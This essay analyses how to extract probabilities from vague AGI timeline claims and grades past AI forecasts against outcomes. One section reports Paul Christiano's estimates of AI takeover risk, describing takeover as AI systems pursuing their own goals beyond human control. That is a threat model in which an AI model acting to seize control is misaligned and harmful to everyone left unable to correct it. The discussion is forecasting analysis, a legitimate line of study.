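A forecaster's past accuracy gives a rough probability for flat statements like these. The investor Nathan Benaich, who writes the State of AI Report, grades his predictions every year, and 33 of the 69 so far (48%) have fully come true. Last year, 2 of 10 did. Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. If he is equally sure that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2027, that would leave about a 6% chance that it will. But both men grade themselves, and both records consist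 mostly of easier questions. Benaich's include whether NVIDIA would complete a takeover and whether a video game made by AI would top the charts on Twitch. Average accuracy on such questions is weak evidence about AGI, and I expect 48% is much too high for it.

### Limits from the speaker's other beliefs

An event can't be more probable than another event it requires, so a statement about risk can imply a statement about timelines.

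Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and people who wanted to stop them would be helpless. Takeover requires AI capable of it, so his probability of such AI by November 2029 must be at least as high as his probability of takeover.

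Christiano put a number on "high", which on its own would give a very uncertain floor, since many people would call a 10% risk of losing control of the world high. He thinks takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible, and he hopes the true risk is lower because governments may intervene. This implies he puts the chance of AI capable of takeover within three years at about 50% or more if nobody slows down. LEAP's experts gave AGI a 2% to 7% chance by 2030. Takeover might not require AI that is good at every desk job, but that difference in milestones is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

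A lower bound can be far below the speaker's actual estimate. A week later, Christiano gave figures for the next year in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026). He put the risk of takeover at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. Someone who knew only the takeover figure would have inferred only that the chance of superintelligence was above 10%.

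The two sets of figures fit together reasonably well. If the chance of superintelligence stays at one third in each year, it reaches 70% after three years:

1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70

An even chance of takeover would then mean that superintelligence has about a 70% chance of leading to takeover. This fits his view, as Patel summarises it, that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

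News reports can obscure these distinctions. Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) covered the lectures under a headline about a "three-year alarm bell", which a reader could easily mistake for an expected date. Christiano was describing a period with meaningful risk in its first six to twelve months and much of the remaining risk later. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) leads with Christiano's seat on the board but notes that he was speaking as a private citizen, so his figures shouldn't count as OpenAI's forecast.

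The same rule can set an upper limit on a probability. The State of AI Report also predicts for 2027 that an autonomous AI team, setting its own agenda, will beat human-led research on AI models given equal time and computing power. AGI in the usual sense should be able to do that, so "AGI 2027" can hardly be more likely than this narrower prediction. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, writes that sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement "remains to be demonstrated". Perhaps he has a weaker kind of AGI in mind. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich grades a prediction with several conditions on all of them, not on the easiest. That doesn't help with "AGI 2027", which has no conditions to grade.

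### Anthropic's "powerful AI" as a list of tests

AI companies rarely publish forecasts, and when they do, the wording can change from one document to the next. Redwood Research published Ryan Greenblatt's attempt to work out what Anthropic was predicting. In its March 2025 announcement of a policy submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The submission itself used the weaker "could emerge as soon as", as did an earlier essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the submission also said that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

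Greenblatt took that last phrase to mean a chance of perhaps 80%. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, 80% by January 2029 would imply about 60% by the end of April 2027. If most of the chance fell in 2028, the figure for early 2027 could be 25%, which roughly fits the word "could". Greenblatt used 50% for the sake of argument.

He then replaced the description of powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with three abilities:

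- AI can do all or virtually all AI research and development without human help.
- In most scientific fields, it can do virtually all the research at a given company that people could do remotely.
- It can do the great majority of remote office jobs.

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction is false. So that people could check it sooner, Greenblatt also compressed the scenario in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length and listed what people should see along the way if powerful AI finishes training in March 2027.

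| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | – | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Does virtually all AI research and development |

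Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look like the row for March.

The evidence for the speed-up column now conflicts with the evidence for the task column. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, which would put the company ahead of the June row. But METR found that as of October AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, and in Naam's figures, the real tasks that AI completes at an 80% success rate inside OpenAI and Google are minutes long. The task evidence seems more trustworthy than self-reports, and it suggests that the December row is out of reach. The tests therefore let people check Anthropic's prediction before its deadline, although they can still dispute the measurements. Anthropic could also reply that it never accepted Greenblatt's definition, his 50% or his intermediate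 steps.

OpenAI's statement is harder to convert into a median estimate. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced internal goals that include automated AI research by March 2028, but said the company "may be quite wrong" about the dates. A company can set a goal it expects to miss, because an ambitious date motivates staff and attracts investors. The goals show only that OpenAI's leaders don't think the dates are absurd.

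### Why a believer might refuse a bet

Economists often suggest that people who won't state a probability should bet. Vasco Grilo, who donates mainly to animal welfare and doubts short timelines, offered such a bet in January 2025. Under the terms in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025), he pays $10,000, adjusted for inflation, if Metaculus' question about superintelligent AI resolves by the end of 2028. Otherwise, the other person pays him the same amount in January 2029. He had messaged some prominent people about similar bets without success, and suspected that they don't really believe in short timelines.

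There are several other explanations. One is a problem that also affects betting markets, which is that money may be of little use to the winner afterwards. Let p be the believer's chance of superintelligence by the deadline, and q the chance that she gets paid and can still use the money if it arrives. If she is certain to pay when she loses, she gains on average only when

p × q > 1 − p, which means p > 1 / (1 + q)

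A bettor who expects an 80% chance of being paid if she wins needs a chance of winning above 56% to expect a profit. If she puts the chance of payment at 10%, she needs 91%. Grilo acknowledges this problem and offers a later deadline to compensate. In his example, a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance of payment leave an expected profit of 8% of the stake. He also accepts that no deadline would satisfy someone pessimistic enough about getting paid.

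The definition of the milestone is another obstacle. Metaculus' definition of superintelligence covers any task that people could do in 2021, including playing professional sport and preparing food. Someone who expects AI to do all office work by 2028 could still bet against superintelligence because they doubt that robots will play professional football. One commenter noted that the question measures the time between "weak AGI" and superintelligence, so a dispute about weak AGI could prevent a clear resolution, and then nobody would be paid. Another thought that a donor with short timelines would rather give the money away now than lock it up until 2029.

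Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning, but paying them in advance solves this problem. The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017. "The optimist prepays the pessimist," Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. The pessimist can spend the money while the world lasts, and pays back more if people are still around on 1 January 2030.

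Bets like this can also bracket a probability if people consider them at more than one price. A commenter on Grilo's offer proposed to take $10,000 at once and, if superintelligence hadn't arrived by January 2029, return it with an extra fraction x. He would refuse at x = 1 but would start to consider it at about x = 0.5. If money in hand grows by 5% a year, the loan is worth taking when

p > 1 − 1.05⁴ / (1 + x)

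That is 39% for x = 1 and 19% for x = 0.5. If he cared only about money, he put the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028 between 19% and 39%. But "start to consider" isn't a firm commitment, and someone who dislikes debt would want better terms than his beliefs alone require.

Accepting a prepaid bet can also be misleading evidence of what someone believes. In 2024 Grilo sent €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI on behalf of Greg Colbourn, who supports it. Under the terms in Grilo (2024), *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn owes Grilo €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. If money grows at 5% a year, that looks like a good deal only for someone who sees at least a 40% chance of extinction by then. But Colbourn explained that he mainly wanted to signal his concern, and that a given sum was worth far more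 to PauseAI in 2024 than twice that sum in 2028. If so, the deal would make sense to him even if he were sure to survive. Commenters added that an ordinary loan would have been cheaper and wouldn't need repaying after extinction either. Colbourn replied that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan.

Bets on earlier milestones can be settled before AGI arrives, so the winner can collect even if AGI later ends the world. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one event on a list would happen by the start of 2026. The list included high scores on every subject of the MMLU test and a billion-dollar training run. A small play-money market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, put their chance of winning at 8% in early 2025. The bet measured beliefs about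 the listed events, and two people could agree on all of them while still disagreeing by decades about when AGI would arrive.

### Careers, savings and grants

What people do can reveal a timeline when they would choose differently if they expected AGI later. Consider someone who turns down a six-year doctorate because she thinks that AGI will soon make her work irrelevant. Suppose the doctorate would make her k times as useful afterwards, AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year, and she would otherwise never retire. With an annual rate of arrival h, starting work now gives her 1/h useful years on average. Taking the doctorate first is worth k × e^(−6h) / h. She should skip it if her median wait for AGI is less than

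6 × ln 2 / ln k years

This comes to 10.3 years if the doctorate would increase her usefulness by half, 6 years if it would double it, and 3.8 years if it would triple it. An observer therefore has to know how much more useful she thinks the doctorate would make her, and whether she wanted to do one in the first place.

Savings are even harder to interpret. A pension is most useful if AGI comes late or changes little, so someone who gives AGI a 70% chance before she retires may still sensibly pay into one for the other 30% of cases. Stopping her contributions would be stronger evidence of her timeline, unless she needed the money. Grants are similarly ambiguous. A funder who supports only projects that finish within three years may expect AGI by then, or may give it a one-in-ten chance and think that other funders neglect that possibility.

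Behaviour also changes little when a forecast moves to a nearby date. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Nikola, 2024) collected advice on living and working with a median AGI forecast of 2027, drawing on workshops with around 50 people. In February 2026 Nikola moved his median to the end of 2029. Both dates were three to four years away when he gave them, so much the same advice would have applied each time, and someone watching only his behaviour might not have noticed the change.

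### The case for keeping quiet

Yudkowsky gives the best-known reasons for refusing to name a year. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he calls naming one cognitively harmful, and fears that his stated probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions". A person's sense of AI progress may rest on thousands of observations she can't list. When she has to give a figure, she may choose whatever is easiest to justify, such as a round number or a colleague's median, and then start to believe it. Yudkowsky also worries that thinking about AGI dates is bad for people's mental health, and argues that people almost never time a new technology correctly until it is about two years away.

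Published numbers can mislead other people as well. Readers remember the year and forget the conditions attached to it, as newspapers did with *AI 2027*. A prominent forecaster's median can pull other forecasters' estimates towards it. A precise figure such as "37%" looks calculated even when it is a hunch.

Anyone who acts on a timeline is already using a probability. A funder who rejects a ten-year project because AGI is too close has decided that the chance of AGI within ten years is high enough to outweigh the project's benefits. If the funder leaves that probability unstated, colleagues can't check it, and it is no more accurate. Because Nikola had given numbers, he could see and say, when he moved his median, that his quantitative predictions for 2025 had been a bit too optimistic about AI. Someone who had only called AGI "close" in 2024 could still call it close now without admitting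 a mistake.

Yudkowsky has come close to giving a number. *Biological Anchors* treats his bet with Caplan as implying even odds on 2030, though it describes the bet as not entirely serious.

Avoiding false precision is a good reason to give a range, such as "between 20% and 50% by 2030", but not to give no estimate at all. The worry about influencing others is a stronger reason to withhold a forecast. A well-known figure may reasonably keep hers out of the newspapers, but she should still tell the people who share a budget with her.

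### From "very soon" to a range

Suppose a grantmaker says in December 2026 that AGI is very soon, but won't give a probability. By AGI she means AI that can do any desk job. In conversation she says it will "probably" arrive before 2030 and puts the chance of AI takeover by then at one in five. She thinks a takeover would require AGI. She has advised a student to skip a six-year doctorate that would have doubled his usefulness. She would accept $10,000 now and repay $15,000 in January 2030 if AGI hasn't arrived, but she wouldn't agree to repay $20,000.

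| Evidence | Implied chance of AGI before 2030 |
|---|---|
| "Probably", on Kent's scale | 63% to 87% |
| One-in-five chance of takeover | At least 20% |
| Advice to skip the doctorate | At least 29% |
| The bets she would accept and refuse | 23% to 42% |

The doctorate figure assumes that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year, and the betting figures assume that money grows at 5%. No single probability fits every row, because she sounds more confident than her bets imply. Both conflicting rows are imprecise, since some people say "probably" when they mean slightly better than even, and she may have refused the larger repayment because she dislikes risk or expects a dispute over whether AGI has arrived. A fair reading is between 30% and 70%.

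This shows that she disagrees with LEAP's experts, who gave 2% to 7%. She also seems somewhat more confident than the AI safety leaders, who gave 25% in February. But it doesn't show whether her view differs from Metaculus' November forecast of about 47%, so anyone citing Metaculus against her would first need to ask her for a number.

The range also affects her grant decisions. A project that AGI would make pointless, and that pays off only in 2030, has to be 1.4 times as good as one that pays off now if she gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by then, and 3.3 times as good if she gives it 70%. She can reject a slow project that is only slightly better than a fast one without settling on a figure, but if the slow project is twice as good, she has to decide whether the chance is above or below 50%.

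## How past forecasts have fared

AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet score forecasts of when it will, such as LEAP's 2050 or a grantmaker's "very soon". But many of the same people have forecast test scores, company revenue and mathematical proofs, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. Most groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve on these measures. However, some famous predictions were far too early, and forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on the economy by now were right.

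### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd looked back at 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a LEAP panelist. The group figures for the 80% time horizon come from the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
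| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3; Todd: 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Todd had expected faster progress on both than most panelists, so his forecasts missed by less than those of the typical expert, superforecaster or member of the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030.

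Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to keep rising by the same number of points, when steady progress may instead double them each period. A score that had risen from 2% to 4% would then go to 8%, 16% and 32% before leveling off near the top.

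Todd was grading his own forecasts, and he chose which questions to discuss. The timing of his review also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. Four of the five questions in the table concern the end of 2026, and by October a forecast for December could already have proved too low but not yet too high. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high.

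Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page reports that the group corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026. Some of the rise from 40% to 94% may therefore come from the corrections, although AI had passed Todd's 32% before Epoch AI made them.

### Forecasts that reached their deadline

Questions whose deadlines have passed give a fairer test, because forecasters had the same chance to be too high as too low. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave the eventual scores on three AI tests (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) probabilities of 9%, 7% and 20%, while experts gave 21%, 25% and 44%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' early errors about the growth of training computation are more directly relevant to AGI dates than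 their errors about test scores, because every compute-based timeline model uses that growth as an input.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Adjusting all their technology forecasts toward faster progress would therefore have made the climate forecasts worse.

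People who already expected AGI soon made more accurate forecasts about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
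| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks excellent partly because many people answered late. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% at the end of 2024, already above the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before o3 was announced. For the revenue forecast, the survey gave an outdated starting figure, but even threefold growth from the correct figure would have produced only about $19 billion.

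Metaculus users have also predicted AI less well than other subjects. Vasco Grilo compared their forecasts on yes-or-no questions with Laplace's rule of succession. The forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points on 1,373 questions of all kinds, but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The AI questions may have been harder.

### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, Alexander graded the forecasts that researchers gave AI Impacts in 2016 for 32 milestones, and judged the survey "just right". Respondents dated six milestones too early and six too late. They correctly predicted that AI would write high-school history essays in 2023. Their only serious mistake was being 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by that year.

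The researchers who answered the same questions in 2022 did much worse. By the time Alexander wrote, nine milestones had come earlier than they expected, and they had given eight of those less than a 10% chance of coming so early. AI had reached some of them before the survey began. Respondents expected AI to write Python code for simple algorithms by 2025, although it had done so in 2021, and to play poker well enough to win the World Series by 2027, although it had done so in 2019. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five more milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

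The earliest of the 2022 dates was 2024, so none could have proved too early by the time Alexander wrote. The low probabilities respondents gave to what happened are therefore more informative than the count of nine dates too late and none too early.

Alexander suspects that the 2016 respondents were partly lucky. In both surveys, people seem to have described moderately hard tasks as five to ten years away. That estimate was about right in 2016 and far too long in 2022. The forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later in the six years between the surveys.

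The favourable verdict on the 2016 forecasts also left out the most distant ones, which nobody could grade in 2023. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and respondents in 2022 expected it in 2037. AI has now done this, 40 years before the first date and 11 years before the second.

Respondents were also poor at predicting which milestones AI would reach first. The order they expected in 2022 had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. This matters for AGI because its date depends on whichever task takes longest.

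### Mathematics

According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important problems, and in November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem.

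The researchers gave a date 30 years away, the interval Platt's law describes. They may have chosen it to mean "hard but possible", without estimating how fast AI was improving at mathematics.

LEAP's experts were closer, but they still expected slower progress than occurred. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report quartiles of 30% and 81%. If the chance was the same every year, these forecasts imply only about a 7% chance by September 2026 for the median expert and about 12% for an expert at the upper quartile. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027.

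A few people did expect it. In January 2025 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. OpenAI announced its solution 20 months later. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

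### Grading *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario by comparing how fast each quantity had changed with how fast they had predicted it would. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was at 65% of the scenario's pace. The result depended on how they averaged. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, but counting each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

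AI 2027 overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best model scored 74.5%. It slightly underestimated revenue, predicting $18 billion a year for the leading company for a point when OpenAI was earning about $20 billion. The revenue gap later widened. For September 2026, it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year, while Todd puts Anthropic's annual revenue that month at around $65 billion.

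The worst grade was for uplift, which had grown at only 17% of the predicted pace. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the grade was low mainly because they now thought AI had been less helpful in early 2025 than they had believed when they wrote the scenario. They said uplift had since grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower base.

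In July they revised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%. They also recorded clear misses. China had not combined its AI companies into a national project, and a survey measure of public concern about AI had not risen, which was their largest numerical error.

Converting a pace into a date is simple. An event that the scenario places m months after its start in April 2025 should arrive after

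m / pace

months. The scenario's superintelligence arrives near the end of 2027, after about 32 months. At 65% of the pace that becomes 49 months, or spring 2029, and at 75% it becomes 43 months, or autumn 2028. The July revision therefore brought superintelligence about six months closer.

METR then published its estimate that AI was accelerating Anthropic's progress. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that, if METR was right, AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. In nine months, AI's contribution to its own development had gone from the prediction with the worst grade to evidence that the scenario was too slow. Part of that change is real progress, but nobody can directly observe how much AI speeds up research, and both grades depend on estimates that could change again. An average pace can also hide how the most important prediction fared, since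 a scenario can be too slow on test scores and too fast on automated research.

### Predictions that came too early

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By September it listed five as settled, and only one had come true. That was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano about whether AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025.

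Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code. The oldest missed forecast is from 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. *Situational awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists an earlier date for Musk, the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away.

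Todd judges company leaders less harshly, finding them only a little too optimistic. He suggests that readers would have done well to expect the leaders' six-month predictions to take between six and 18 months. This is compatible with the Ledger's finding, because the Ledger marks a prediction as missed whether it comes true a year late or never. The Ledger also covers only five cases, chosen because they were conspicuous, so it can't show how accurate leaders usually are.

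But a delay that is small for a six-month forecast may be larger for a longer one. In January 2025, Amodei forecast AI smarter than almost all humans in about two years. If leaders' predictions take up to three times as long as they say, this one could come true as late as the start of 2031. If they run up to a year late regardless of the forecast's length, the latest date is the start of 2028. Todd's rule of thumb is consistent with both interpretations.

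Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd also expected this, writing in 2025 that most of the economy would probably continue "pretty much as normal for a while". These small effects are consistent with the surprising growth in revenue, because a hundred billion dollars a year is enormous for two young companies but only about a third of one percent of the roughly $30 trillion American economy.

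### From benchmark errors to AGI dates

Underestimating AI's test scores does not necessarily mean putting AGI too late. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil can expect similar test scores and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart, because they disagree about how much high scores matter.

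Success on RE-Bench, as on the tasks behind METR's time horizons, may not carry over to messier work. RE-Bench has a few self-contained problems with quick feedback, so a model can match the experts on it and still be unable to run a research project.

A forecaster who accepts that her AGI date is too late still can't work out from a test score how much earlier it should be. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94% after 13 months. That is roughly four years early, but also four or five times as fast as he expected. Subtracting four years from LEAP's AGI date of 2050 gives 2046, while dividing the 24-year wait by four or five gives 2031 or 2032. Todd's error is consistent with either correction, so it provides almost no guidance about which to use.

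The underestimates of revenue are harder to dismiss, because customers pay for useful work rather than test scores. According to Second Thoughts, revenue is extraordinarily high for such a young technology but low for systems as capable as the test scores suggest. On that view, revenue can grow quickly even if AI is still a long way from taking over whole jobs.

The results in mathematics showed only a small gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, where Todd had expected a larger one. Forecasters who put AGI late because they thought AI couldn't produce original ideas should now bring their dates forward. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives much less reason to do so to those who expect AI to struggle with messy, long-running office work.
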